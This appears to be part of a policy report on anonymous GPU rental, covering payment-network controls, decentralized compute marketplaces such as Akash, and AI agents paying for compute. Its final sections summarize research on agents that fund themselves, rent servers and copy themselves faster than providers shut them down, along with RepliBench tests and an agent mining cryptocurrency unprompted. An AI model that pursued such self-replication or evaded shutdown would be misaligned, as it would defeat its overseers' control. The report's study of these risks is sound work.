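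The best evidence on how much business moved to cryptocurrency comes from vDOS, one of the largest booters. In 2016 a hacker obtained its database, which covered the months before and after the cutoff. *Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, 2017) found that vDOS had earned more than $597,000 in two years and launched 915,000 attacks. According to the paper's monthly figures, reported by KrebsOnSecurity (2017), Bitcoin revenue rose by $6,360, or 71 percent, after the cutoff, which implies that it had been roughly $9,000 a month before.

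| Period | PayPal | Bitcoin | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five months before August 2015 | $28,500 | About $9,000 | About $37,500 |
| August 2015 | $16,100 | About $15,300 | About $31,400 |
| Last full month of data, mid-2016 | Little or nothing | Nearly all revenue | Just over $20,000 |

In the first month, Bitcoin made up for about half of what the site lost through PayPal. Over the following year, the site's $28,500 in PayPal revenue disappeared, while its Bitcoin revenue rose by around $11,000. On these figures, roughly two-fifths of the PayPal business moved to cryptocurrency and three-fifths was lost. The site also tried other card payment processors. These brought in $18,167 in September 2015 but only $1,700 the next June, as one after another apparently found out what the site was selling. The number of attacks fell by about 40 percent, from just under 100,000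 a month to just under 60,000, although the attack records were incomplete.

These figures come from one site and have no comparison group, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. But they agree with *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy), which found in the same database that people using regulated payment methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. Customers who left vDOS may have gone to a competitor, but they had fewer alternatives because PayPal was closing accounts at many sites at once.

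A provider facing a similar cutoff today would probably lose fewer customers. In 2015 a teenager who wanted to attack a rival gamer had to learn what Bitcoin was, find an exchange and accept a changing price. Buying a dollar stablecoin is easier, and people who rent GPUs are better than most at following technical instructions. The cutoff alone also didn't keep up the pressure on attack sites. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), a study of a later police operation, describes almost a decade of law enforcement action against sites that had by then moved to cryptocurrency.

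The attack sites could not satisfy PayPal, because attacking other people's computers is a crime. A GPU provider could keep its card account just by checking its customers, so its decision would depend on how much it would lose by refusing. Before the cutoff, vDOS took about three-quarters of its revenue through PayPal. A GPU firm that relied on cards that heavily would almost certainly comply, but one that earned most of its money in stablecoins might give up its card account.

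### Gambling, guns and games

The United States makes card companies help enforce its online gambling laws. The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 and its regulations, which companies had to follow from June 2010, require payment systems to have procedures for identifying and blocking payments to illegal gambling sites. Card issuers can do much of this by declining online payments with the gambling merchant code, 7995. The law protects them from lawsuits when they block a payment they reasonably believe is illegal.

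Within a year, prosecutors had charged the founders of the three largest poker sites serving Americans with getting around the blocks on gambling payments. According to the indictment, the sites and their payment agents had set up fake online shops that claimed to sell goods such as jewelry and golf balls. The blocks also affected legal businesses. After New Jersey licensed online casinos in 2013, many card issuers kept declining payments to them, and the networks had to create a separate code for licensed sites. GPU rental is legal almost everywhere, so a new code for it could lead issuers to decline payments to every provider, including those that check their customers carefully.

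Banks and gun owners' groups disagreed over whether gun shops should have their own merchant category code. Amalgamated Bank argued that a code would help card issuers notice suspicious buying. The man who killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016 had spent more than $26,000 on cards in the preceding twelve days, partly on guns and ammunition. The standards body approved code 5723 in September 2022, after rejecting an earlier application. Gun owners' groups objected that the code would create a list of gun buyers, and that it wouldn't show whether a customer had bought a rifle or a hunting jacket.

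Visa, Mastercard and American Express suspended their plans to use a merchant code for gun stores in March 2023, as Republican states moved to ban it. More than a dozen states went on to prohibit or limit the code, while California, Colorado and New York passed laws requiring it. The gun code doesn't show what a customer bought, and a GPU code would likewise show the card issuer that a customer had rented GPUs but not what ran on them. A GPU code might cause less anger because there is no constitutional right to rent a GPU, but the networks have seen how quickly a merchant code can become a political problem.

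The 2025 dispute over adult games involved no new code or law. An Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others asking them to stop processing payments for games that depicted rape and incest. In July Steam, the largest PC games store, removed many adult games and began to forbid content that might violate the standards of its payment processors or the card networks. A smaller store, itch.io, hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, which also affected developers whose work nobody had complained about.

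Mastercard said publicly that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on game sites. Valve, the company that runs Steam, replied that it had asked to speak to Mastercard directly but had heard only from processors and acquirers, which cited a Mastercard rule against illegal or "brand-damaging" transactions. Both accounts could be true, because a network can write a general rule that an acquirer, fearing a fine, applies more strictly than the network intended. If the networks told acquirers to watch for anonymous GPU rental, some acquirers would probably drop small GPU firms instead of looking into how those firms check their customers.

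### Where GPU rental differs

In most of these cases the product was illegal, or the campaigners believed it should be, and the seller's main business was the problem. GPU rental is an ordinary business that a small minority of customers misuse. The networks' general rules against illegal transactions wouldn't apply to a provider that rented chips to an anonymous student. The networks would need a new rule, and they have little commercial reason to write one, because they earn money from every sale and buyers don't blame Visa when someone breaks passwords on a rented GPU.

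Card network rules would also miss the customers who use the most computing, because they pay by bank transfer. Such rules could work quite well for self-service accounts, particularly at providers outside the United States that have no American parent and buy few controlled chips.

The biggest providers could also resist. In November 2021 Amazon announced that it would stop accepting Visa credit cards issued in the United Kingdom because of their cost, but it dropped the plan in January, two days before it was due to take effect. A network is unlikely to risk a similar dispute over GPU rental. Small providers lack that power, so if the networks wrote the rule alone, they might enforce it strictly against small firms but negotiate with Amazon. A government that wanted the same rule for every provider could follow the gambling law by stating which payments are unacceptable and leaving the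 card companies to stop them.

### Private companies as regulators

Supporters of payment controls argue that they work quickly and cheaply. McCoy and colleagues note that a test purchase costing a few tens of dollars could get a merchant account closed within weeks, and that the seller always lost more than the complainant had spent. A court case against a company in another country might take years. Merchants also agree to the network's rules when they sign up. Visa and Mastercard already refuse to handle some things that are legal in one place and illegal in another, so on this view a rule about anonymous customers would be one more condition.

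Critics object that a business can't easily do without Visa and Mastercard, so its agreement to their rules doesn't mean much. The networks don't hold hearings before they change a rule, and a merchant that loses its account may never learn who complained. After WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables in late 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to it, although no court had found that it broke the law. WikiLeaks later said it had lost 95 percent of its revenue. People from different political camps have made the same complaint about the treatment of sex workers, gun dealers and conservative groups.

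Acquirers also have an incentive to be too strict. An acquirer might earn a few thousand dollars a year from a small GPU firm, and a single fine could exceed that. The acquirer loses little by closing the account, but the firm may then spend five years on a list that keeps it from accepting cards anywhere. If networks adopted a GPU rule, it would be fairer to publish the standard, give firms time to correct a failed test, and reserve the list for those that lied.

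President Trump sided with the critics in an August 7, 2025 executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*. He told federal banking regulators to stop using "reputation risk" as grounds for pressing banks to drop customers, and to look for banks that had cut people off over their political or religious beliefs, or over lawful business activities that the bank disfavored for political reasons. Supporters of the order pointed to Operation Choke Point, a Justice Department program begun in 2013 that investigated banks serving payday lenders and other unpopular businesses. Banks say they close many accounts because of money-laundering rules, and that the law often forbids them to tell the customer why. Some critics of the order see it as a new form of political pressure, because the government is now telling banks which customers to keep.

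The order doesn't prevent card networks from requiring identification. A published rule that applied to every GPU provider would be hard to describe as political discrimination, and the order targets banks and other financial companies through their regulators. But an acquirer that dropped a provider for accepting stablecoins would take a risk, because the administration has named the cryptocurrency industry as a victim of unfair account closures. An American bank might therefore want Congress or the Commerce Department to require identification checks before it enforced them.

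State governments could also interfere. A state that wanted to attract data centers could ban a merchant code for GPU rental, as other states banned the one for gun shops. Mastercard excuses a bank from any rule that would force it to break local law, provided the bank promptly explains the conflict in writing.

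## How decentralized marketplaces and crypto-native providers would respond

Card networks can't enforce their rules on a provider that takes only cryptocurrency, because it has no card account to lose. Some of these crypto-native providers are ordinary companies apart from how they take payment. Others are decentralized marketplaces, which divide the work among a website, a blockchain and many chip owners. A law requiring providers to check their customers would have to specify who counts as the provider in such a marketplace.

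Akash, a marketplace created by the American company Overclock Labs, is useful to examine because its documentation covers every step of a rental. Most of its chip owners are data center operators with spare machines.

### How a rental on Akash works

To rent one H100 on Akash Network, a customer writes a specification listing the software to run, the hardware it needs and the most they will pay, according to Akash's *Deployments & Lifecycle*. They submit it to the blockchain with a deposit of at least about $5 in ACT, credits worth about a dollar each. The deposit goes into escrow, an account that pays out only under fixed conditions.

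The specification opens an order that lasts about five minutes. Chip owners run software that watches for new orders and bids on them, usually within two minutes. Owners must put down a refundable deposit with each bid, partly so that nobody floods the network with free bids. When the customer accepts a bid, the blockchain records a lease with both parties' addresses and the price.

The customer then sends instructions directly to the chip owner over the internet, without putting them on the blockchain. These specify the software, its settings and any credentials needed to fetch private files. The owner's machine starts the software, usually within a minute. The escrow account then pays the owner for each new block on the blockchain, about every six seconds. An H100 at $2.74 an hour costs just under half a cent per block, so a $5 deposit would last a little under two hours. If the customer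 stops early, the escrow account returns the rest of the deposit.

Before March 2026, Akash customers could pay in a stablecoin. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, which summarizes a report by the research firm Messari, explains that customers' payments now buy the network's own cryptocurrency, AKT, which is then destroyed to create a second token, ACT. People can't trade ACT with each other. Chip owners convert the ACT they earn back into AKT. An owner who pays for electricity in dollars then has to sell the AKT, often on an exchange that knows who they are.

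### Who could check the customer

Console, Akash's website, is the obvious place for an identity check. Customers can sign up there with an email address and pay by card. Console then turns the money into ACT, so these customers never handle cryptocurrency, according to Akash Network's *How Funding Works*. Akash Network's *Console Split* reports that card users accounted for over 85 percent of spending on Console when the project proposed splitting it in two.

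In May 2026 the website stopped serving customers who use self-custody wallets. Beauchamp explained in *Introducing Console Air* that these customers moved to a separate open-source program that they run themselves. The program gives access to the same blockchain and chips. An identity rule for the website would therefore apply almost entirely to people whom card issuers can usually already identify. It would miss customers who pay from self-custody wallets, because they reach the blockchain without going through a company.

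The computers that maintain the blockchain accept any valid order from any address, but AKT holders can change what counts as valid. They approved the March payment system with 99.7 percent of the vote, and it took effect ten days after voting closed. They could vote to accept orders only from addresses that an approved company had verified, but they have little reason to do so unless a law threatens them. Akash also has recognizable leaders, such as its founder, Greg Osuri, who announced in October 2025 that the project would abandon its own blockchain for another, according to The Block's *Akash Network to deprecate its Cosmos chain, begin search for new network*. Akash has since chosen Solana.

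Chip owners are better placed than the blockchain to check customers, because they can refuse a customer before the rental starts. They see the customer's blockchain address and receive the software, but not a name. They can also program their bidding software to answer only addresses on a list, as *Provider Bid Customization* describes. In a discussion of a funding request, *Praetor Funding Proposal #92*, a participant suggested that owners could rely on outside organizations to admit only people who had completed KYC, or only a school's students. This would need no change to the blockchain, but owners who skipped the check could win business from those who didn't.

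Akash does more to identify the people who supply chips than the customers who use their own wallets. Akash's *Terms of Service* (2026) require owners who connect a gaming GPU at home to give a name, an email address and a wallet address, and to declare that they aren't in a sanctioned country. Data center owners can ask for an audit, and customers can choose to rent only from audited owners. Akash has a commercial reason for these checks because they protect customers from bad machines. It has no similar reason to ask wallet users for a name, since their money is already in escrow.

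A company-run marketplace such as Runpod, which accepts cryptocurrency, opens the accounts, holds the credit and decides who may start a machine. According to ConductAtlas, which keeps copies of companies' terms, Runpod customers must declare that they aren't in an embargoed country or on a sanctions list, and a false declaration is grounds for closing the account. If the law required more than a declaration, Runpod could add an identity check at sign-up for both card and cryptocurrency customers.

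| Stage of the rental | Akash through its website | Akash from the customer's own wallet | Company-run marketplace that takes cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | The website's operator | Nobody | The company |
| Paying | The card issuer | An exchange, if the coins came from one | The payment company or an exchange |
| Getting a machine | The website's operator or the chip owner | The chip owner | The company |
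| Running the software | The chip owner | The chip owner | The company or the chip owner |

### How much computing these marketplaces have

Aethir's *Decentralized GPU Compute* (2026) claims nearly 440,000 GPUs in one place and about 440,000 "GPU containers" in another, across 94 countries. A container is a packaged unit of computing and need not be a whole chip. According to *Akash Network pitches the Homenode thesis*, Aethir's competitor io.net claimed more than 300,000 verified GPUs in early 2026, but it is unclear how many were in use.

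Akash publishes enough data to compare its claims with actual use. It reported more than 1,000 GPUs and 60 percent average utilization in 2025. Messari's averages for the first quarter of 2026 were 334 GPUs available and 84 in use, down by more than half from the previous quarter. TokenPost gives the utilization rate as 33.7 percent, but 84 out of 334 is 25 percent. By about June, *Akash Network AKT*, a blog post for investors, reported 249 GPUs, 119 of them in use.

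| Period | GPUs available | GPUs in use | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Akash Network's own figures | More than 1,000 | 60 percent on average | More than $13,000 on a record day |
| First quarter of 2026, TokenPost | 334 | 84 | $253,250 in the quarter |
| About June 2026, *Akash Network AKT* | 249 | 119 | About $4,950 a day in May |

Akash's customers had spent a total of $5 million by early 2026, according to Javed's *Q1 2026 Report*. At $2.74 per H100 per hour, that would rent the 760 H100s in the export-rule threshold for about 100 days. Akash took in as much in the first quarter of 2026 as CoreWeave, whose 2025 revenue was about $5 billion, did every half hour. Growth resumed in the spring, and daily revenue roughly doubled between February and May, but May's daily revenue would still pay for only about 75 H100s around the clock.

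Akash's 334 GPUs were a small supply for training leading models. Even if all of them had been H100s, they would have totaled about 5.3 million TPP, less than half the threshold for a single data center. Many were less powerful chips, and the 334 came from 58 separate owners. Akash also averaged 583 active leases with only 84 GPUs in use, so most leases involved no GPU. In February 2026, the network opened early access for owners of home gaming cards such as the RTX 4090, which are better suited to running finished models than to training large ones.

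Training a large model requires many chips that exchange data constantly, normally in one building and linked by a special network. Each lease on Akash is with one owner, and separate leases don't come with such a network. Developers can train over ordinary internet connections instead. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model this way on machines across three continents. Such methods work at a much smaller scale than a leading developer's data center, and developers must also coordinate machines that may become unavailable at any time.

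Nanos and colleagues tested GPU.net, which advertised 121,000 GPUs from 42 suppliers. Every H100 and H200 in the SXM version, which is built for fast links between chips, returned a booking error. They were able to rent one H100 in the slower PCIe version and a machine with two L40S chips, a weaker type. This test covered one marketplace at one time and can't show how many of the advertised chips exist, since a marketplace can list capacity that its suppliers have already sold elsewhere.

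The reviewers also found that the H100 was in a Montreal data center belonging to NexGen Cloud and the L40S was in a Melbourne data center belonging to Sharon AI. Both are ordinary companies that regulators can find, even though the customer had dealt with a marketplace that the reviewers describe as decentralized and crypto-focused.

### The 2024 account of Chinese engineers

In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese AI engineers were using brokers to rent advanced Nvidia chips located outside China. Some used cryptocurrency to stay anonymous, according to Quartz's *Nvidia chips are banned in China*. Renting was also easier than smuggling chips into China. Zuhair's summary of the report, *Chinese Engineers Reportedly Accessing NVIDIA's High-End AI Chips*, describes one supplier, a former bitcoin miner, who had raised money from investors and installed about 300 servers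 in a Brisbane data center. These rental arrangements did not break American law at the time.

H100 servers usually hold eight GPUs each, so the Brisbane site would have had about 2,400 H100s. That is seven times as many GPUs as Akash offered in early 2026, and three times the threshold in the November 2026 export rule. If a Chinese company rented them all today, the data center would fall under that rule.

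The Brisbane servers were one large installation with a known operator, investors and a landlord, although Zuhair calls the business decentralized. The supplier was easy to find and question, even though cryptocurrency could hide the customer from the public. The story is therefore better evidence that brokers will serve anonymous customers than that marketplaces of scattered owners can supply them at scale. It describes particular deals, and nobody has measured how common such deals were.

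By 2025, some Chinese companies were taking their data abroad on hard drives and using American chips in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*. Their engineers went to the data centers in person, so they weren't relying on anonymous payment.

### Complying, blocking or leaving

A company that runs a website would probably comply first, by checking identities there. Akash Console already has its customers' email addresses and card details, so it would mainly need to add a document check. Akash's enthusiasts might object less than expected, because wallet users have already left Console. Regulators might be less satisfied, because the checks would miss those users.

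Verified tiers would be an easier change for customers. Akash Network's Console already has a version of them, for commercial reasons. It once offered $10 of free credit without any sign-up, which the *Console* proposal described as looser than common practice at rival services. Akash's *Quick Start* now describes a $1 trial for anyone with an email address. The trial covers GPUs up to the RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, and customers must add a payment method to rent anything stronger. A regulator could require a passport check at the same point.

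Cryptocurrency exchanges have tried tiered identity checks, but regulators eventually objected. Until July 2021, Binance, the largest exchange, let customers who had given only an email address withdraw up to two bitcoin a day, worth tens of thousands of dollars. After warnings from regulators in several countries, it cut the limit to 0.06 bitcoin that month and required identification from all customers in August. In 2023 it pleaded guilty in the United States to charges that included failing to run a proper anti-money-laundering program and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Binance's limit was far higher than a $1 trial, so a low tier for GPU rental might last longer.

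Some crypto-native businesses refuse whole groups of customers instead of checking them individually. AITECH's *Prohibited Jurisdictions and Sanctions Compliance* excludes shell companies and cryptocurrency mixers. Sahara AI, a platform for AI data, blocks logins from the United States, Canada, China and many other places, according to its *Terms of Use*. Blocking a country is easy because software can guess a visitor's location from their internet address, but visitors can easily fool it. Some companies may not want the block to work. According to prosecutors, Binance said it blocked Americans from its main exchange while its staff helped some of its biggest American customers stay on.

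Moving abroad has mostly just delayed identity checks at exchanges. Deribit, a Dutch cryptocurrency derivatives exchange, moved to Panama in early 2020 to avoid stricter Dutch identity rules, but announced later that year that all its customers would have to identify themselves. Its customers included trading firms that wanted a respectable exchange. A GPU marketplace whose customers care mainly about price would be under less pressure to check identities. It could move its company as easily as Deribit did, and the 2024 Commerce proposal would have covered only American providers and their foreign resellers. Moving the chips would be harder, and American export rules would still apply to them abroad.

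A company can also try to stop being the provider. The exchange ShapeShift began asking for identification in 2018 and dropped the requirement in 2021, after it stopped trading with customers itself and began routing their orders to decentralized exchanges. bZeroX, which ran a trading service, handed control to a group of token holders. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission said the company did this to put the service beyond enforcement, and sued the group. In 2023 a federal court in California treated the group as an association that could be sued, fined it $643,542 and ordered its website shut down. Nobody had appeared to defend the group, so the ruling is a weak precedent, but it shows the risk for people who vote on how a marketplace runs.

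In 2025, President Trump pardoned the founders of Binance and BitMEX, two crypto exchanges that had neglected identity checks. The pardons have made penalties less frightening, and a crypto-native provider would take that into account when deciding whether to comply with a new rule.

### Contesting the rule

The cryptocurrency industry first responded to the 2024 Commerce proposal by asking for exemptions. The Digital Chamber, a trade group, argued in its *Comments on "E.O. 13984/E.O. 14110"* (2024) that decentralized providers may have no direct relationship with their customers, and that small ones lack the resources to comply. It wanted Commerce to exclude blockchain-based products that don't offer cloud computing. It noted that the proposal covered only services that let customers run software of their choosing, and that most blockchain products don't.

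A GPU marketplace does allow it, so that argument would not help Akash. The objection about direct relationships is stronger but also has limits. The chip owner on Akash signs a lease with a particular address and receives instructions from whoever controls it, so the owner has a direct relationship with an unnamed customer.

Blockchain Association's *Department of Commerce Proposed Rulemaking RIN 0694-AJ35* (2024) asked the department to confirm that the people who maintain blockchains are not cloud providers. The association argued that an identity program needs a central company to run it, while those participants work independently and generally have no accounts with users. This is a good argument about the computers that keep Akash's ledger, which only record a lease, but it doesn't cover the owner who is paid to supply the GPU. The association also argued that Commerce could not apply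 the rule to blockchains without first examining the costs and inviting comment, an argument that could support a lawsuit.

The best-known lawsuit of this kind concerned the mixer Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash ran on smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain, and its developers had given up the power to change the most important ones. From April 2022 its website refused wallets on the US sanctions list, but people could still use the contracts without the website. In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned the whole service, including its contract addresses, after North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Use fell steeply but never stopped, because the contracts kept running.

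In a lawsuit funded by the exchange Coinbase, six users of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash challenged the Treasury's sanctions on it. A federal court in Texas ruled for the government in 2023, but in November 2024 an appeals court reversed that decision as it applied to the mixer's unchangeable smart contracts. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the government block property in which foreigners have an interest, and the judges held that a program nobody could own, alter or switch off was not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

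The 2021 executive order on cloud customers rests on the same statute, so a decentralized marketplace would surely cite the Tornado Cash case. Its claim would be weaker, because Akash's token holders can change its blockchain, and TokenPost describes the contracts behind Akash's payment system as upgradeable. Every rental also needs a physical chip, and a rule could apply to the chip's owner without treating any software as property.

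The ruling also didn't protect the people behind Tornado Cash. A Dutch court had already sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. These cases involved billions of dollars in transfers and wouldn't apply directly to GPU rental, but they would still worry the developers of a marketplace that a new law required to check its customers.

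### The case for open access

Providers give several reasons for letting anyone rent. Osuri has argued that a few large companies control cloud computing while useful machines sit idle elsewhere. A marketplace lets the owners of those machines compete for customers, according to Blockworks' *Cloud computing is operated by an anti-competitive oligopoly, says Osuri*. Javed adds that scattered machines can survive an attack or power failure that would knock out a single data center, and points to recent attacks on data centers in the Gulf.

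Aethir argues that companies that depend on one country's cloud providers can lose access when that country changes its export rules, and that smaller companies suffer most. American policy has changed often enough to make this a reasonable fear for a start-up in a country such as Brazil. But Aethir says its network is immune to such risks, which is hard to believe because it advertises Nvidia H100s, H200s and B200s. The November 2026 rule applies to chips like these in data centers outside the United States.

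Identity checks would leave most of these benefits in place. Owners of idle machines could still undercut Amazon if they knew their customers' names, and a machine in Frankfurt would still work if one in the Gulf failed. Card users on Console already get cheap computing without anonymity. But checks would take away the ability to rent without anyone's permission, which *Console Split* calls a core property of the network. That ability matters most to people who can't pass the checks, people who have reason to fear a government, and people who don't think a company should decide who may use a computer.

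### Pressure on the owners of the chips

Someone has to own, house and power every GPU that is rented anonymously. Owners in the United States are liable under sanctions law, like any other American provider. Most owners on a network the size of Akash are too small for the November 2026 export rule to affect them directly; fifty H100s, for example, come to less than a tenth of its threshold.

The GPU owners' landlords may worry more. Many owners rent space and electricity in a data center under a contract that forbids illegal use and lets the landlord cut them off after complaints. The export threshold counts computing across a whole data center, so a landlord with several GPU owners in one building may want to know who the owners' customers are. Someone who rents out GPUs from home depends on an internet provider, whose terms often forbid running a commercial server. Landlords and internet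 providers cannot see who paid for the GPU rental, but they can require the owner to find out.

Chip makers have influence too, because they decide whom to supply when chips are scarce. Nvidia has favored specialist clouds such as CoreWeave in past shortages, and it could make customer checks a condition of sale. It has little incentive to do so unless export officials push for it, since checks slow sales. Such a condition would also not affect chips already in use or sold secondhand.

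A GPU shortage can lead owners to turn away from anonymous customers without any new rule. H100 rental prices had risen 40 percent when SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* appeared in 2026, as AI companies rushed to secure capacity. An owner with good chips can now sign a long contract with an identified company instead of waiting for hourly bids. That may help explain why Akash's supply of GPUs halved in early 2026, although the payment change and other causes could have contributed. If rental prices fall and chips sit idle again, owners will have more reason to accept stablecoins from anonymous customers.

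## AI agents that pay for their own computers

A GPU owner who accepts stablecoins from anyone may one day rent to an AI agent, a program in which an AI model plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser. An agent that controls a cryptocurrency wallet could pay for the servers it runs on. Legal systems don't recognize AI software as a person, so an agent has no passport or company registration to show, and a court can only pursue the people who built or launched it.

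Without access to anonymous payment, a human customer can usually pay by bank card, but an AI agent needs a human's help or a false identity.

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, argues that blockchains should serve AI agents because anyone can take part without permission, while payment systems built for humans don't let agents hold assets. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, see this openness as a danger because a bank can halt a harmful agent's payments, but nobody may be able to halt transfers from a wallet whose keys only the agent holds. They cite an agent that tried to tip someone $100 but sent $450,000 worth of tokens, and another at the Chinese technology company Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency without instructions.

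### Levels of independence

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent could come to run without its developer. It defines a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that earns and spends enough to keep itself running without continuing human involvement, and it divides the path to that point into four levels.

At level 1, a person provides the accounts, computers and money, and can stop the agent by closing the program. A level 2 agent controls its own money and covers its costs, but it still depends on one host, which can shut it down however much money the agent has. At level 3, the agent rents new machines and starts copies of itself there, so closing one account no longer stops it. A level 4 agent also changes its own code and methods when platforms change their rules or its income stops, and it could keep running after its developer lost interest.

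An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue at least covers its costs:

E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(servers) + C(transaction fees) + C(failed attempts)

Qu and colleagues cite a developer's report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite an AI company's figure of about one dollar an hour for running an agent on its model. At that rate, running nonstop for a week would cost $168 and leave the blogging agent about $32 for everything else. The two figures come from different systems, and the income is from a single week. An agent that ran its own model on one H100 at $2.74 an hour would spend $460 a week on the chip alone.

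For level 3, copies must start faster than providers shut them down. Suppose each copy starts another every 20 days and survives for 30 days on average. Each copy then starts 1.5 others on average, and the number of copies grows. If providers shut down each copy after 10 days, it starts half a copy on average, and the copies eventually die out.

An agent has to spend money to meet either condition, and it can't easily open a bank account. Qu and colleagues therefore expect self-sovereign agents to depend on companies that accept cryptocurrency for access to an AI model and for servers to run on. They point out that some companies already sell both this way. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, describes an open-source template for an agent that monitors its wallet balance and has to earn enough to keep running.

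### Whether agents can earn enough

Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that they knew of no fully self-sovereign agent. Their main evidence that agents couldn't yet support themselves was the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete real freelance projects, such as 3D animation and architectural design, at least as well as a professional. They cited a 2025 success rate of 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

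That increase could turn a loss into a profit. Suppose a project pays $100 and costs the agent $20 to attempt. At 2.5 percent, the average attempt brings in $2.50, for a loss of $17.50. At 41.3 percent, it brings in $41.30, for a profit of $21.30.

However, the index supplies the projects, while a freelancer has to find and keep clients. An agent that failed more than half its jobs would soon have bad reviews. Freelance platforms also commonly check identities and pay into bank accounts, so the agent could face an identity check when earning money as well as when spending it. Qu and colleagues add that researchers lack good tests that measure an agent's revenue and costs together.

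Cryptocurrency income avoids the platforms' checks. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account, received a wallet holding a joke cryptocurrency and promoted the currency until its holding was worth more than $1 million, according to Marino and Juels. Most agents with their own wallets have relied on issuing such tokens for income, Qu and colleagues write, and a change in one platform's policy can end that income.

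### Tests of buying computers and passing identity checks

Researchers have tested AI agents' spending in simulations. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave four simple agents 12 tasks related to acquiring resources and copying themselves. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

*RepliBench*, a 2025 paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, divided self-copying into four abilities: getting hold of a model's files, obtaining money and computing power, installing the model on new machines, and keeping access to them. It tested seven leading models on 20 groups of tasks. One task was to open an account with Amazon's cloud service, including simulated email and text-message confirmation. Others involved sending a bitcoin payment and persuading simulated people to hand over money.

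With ten attempts at each task, the best model scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task groups, or on 9 when only the hardest versions were used. The models were good at using compute providers' websites, choosing machines of a suitable size and making cryptocurrency payments. All of them failed completely at a simplified identity check that required them to pose as a person who did not exist. The institute concluded that models would have great difficulty using the traditional financial system without human help. But it expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially, because better image generators had come out since the test.

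The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the best model from early 2023 had succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of the 20 task groups, while two models passed 60 percent by summer 2025. Models still did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. The institute thought the models were unlikely to copy themselves successfully in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in order without anyone noticing.

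These scores are more than a year old, and the jump on the Remote Labor Index suggests that current models would do better. They also come from simplified copies of real services. A bank's identity check is harder to get past than the simulated one, but a small GPU provider's check might not be much harder.

### What machine payment standards record

Companies have built payment systems for agents that work on behalf of people. The most widely used is x402, which Coinbase launched in May 2025 and the Linux Foundation now oversees. When an agent requests a paid resource, such as a data file, the seller's server replies with a price and a wallet address. The agent signs a message authorizing a stablecoin transfer. A company called a facilitator usually submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The server then delivers the file.

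Cloudflare, which helped develop x402, says the buyer needs only a cryptocurrency wallet, not an account. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the signed message contains the two wallet addresses, the amount, a time limit and a one-time number. *Hardening x402* (2026) explains that the seller and the facilitator also receive the resource's web address, a description and a reason for the payment. None of these fields has to name the buyer.

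Sellers can add checks on wallets. An optional extension in the x402 documentation lets a returning buyer prove that they control the same wallet as before. When Coinbase acts as the facilitator, it screens the paying and receiving addresses against sanctions lists and for other signs of risk. Neither check shows whether a person, a company's agent or an agent working for itself sent the money.

To estimate how much agents buy, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made over 280 days on Base, the main blockchain for x402. About 21 percent of the payments were fictitious, for example because a wallet had paid itself, and another 64 percent moved between linked wallets. Only $187,861 could be traced to a named service, and at most $20.3 million was not provably fake. If spent entirely on H100s at today's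 rental price, the smaller amount would have kept about 10 running for the whole period, and the larger about 1,100. Few x402 sellers rent out GPUs, so the number agents actually rented this way was probably much lower.

Some of those linked wallets may have been legitimate. A company that holds wallets for its customers' agents may fund them all from one account, which looks much like one operator posing as many buyers on the ledger. Such a company could still tell an investigator who its customers are, as other hosted-wallet companies can.

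Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) comes closer to recording who is responsible. The user signs a mandate, a digital statement of what the agent may buy, from whom and until when. If the user is present, they approve the final purchase. Otherwise, the mandate authorizes a key that the agent can use within those limits. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) adds that a trusted company providing the agent may sign instead of the user. A credentials provider holds the user's payment methods, so an investigator could start with that provider.

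AP2 does not establish who the agent is, according to Eco, a stablecoin company. A signature alone does not prove the user's legal name either, because that proof depends on whether the credentials provider or a bank has checked the name.

AP2 purchases can also settle through x402, and the mandate then stays off the blockchain. You et al. tested 12 ways of authorizing such payments on copies of working blockchain programs. With the usual x402 method, a payment for one order could pass as payment for another at the same price, so a provider couldn't treat the transfer alone as proof that a particular user had ordered a particular machine. The researchers showed that a wallet can prevent this by replacing the random one-time number with a fingerprint of the mandate's terms.

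OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) uses existing payment systems. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes how ACP gives the agent a payment token that works only for a set amount, merchant and period.

| Standard | What authorizes the payment | Who may be able to name a person |
|---|---|---|
| x402 | A message signed by a wallet | The wallet company, if the wallet is hosted |
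| AP2 | A mandate from the user, or from a key the user authorized | The company holding the user's payment method |
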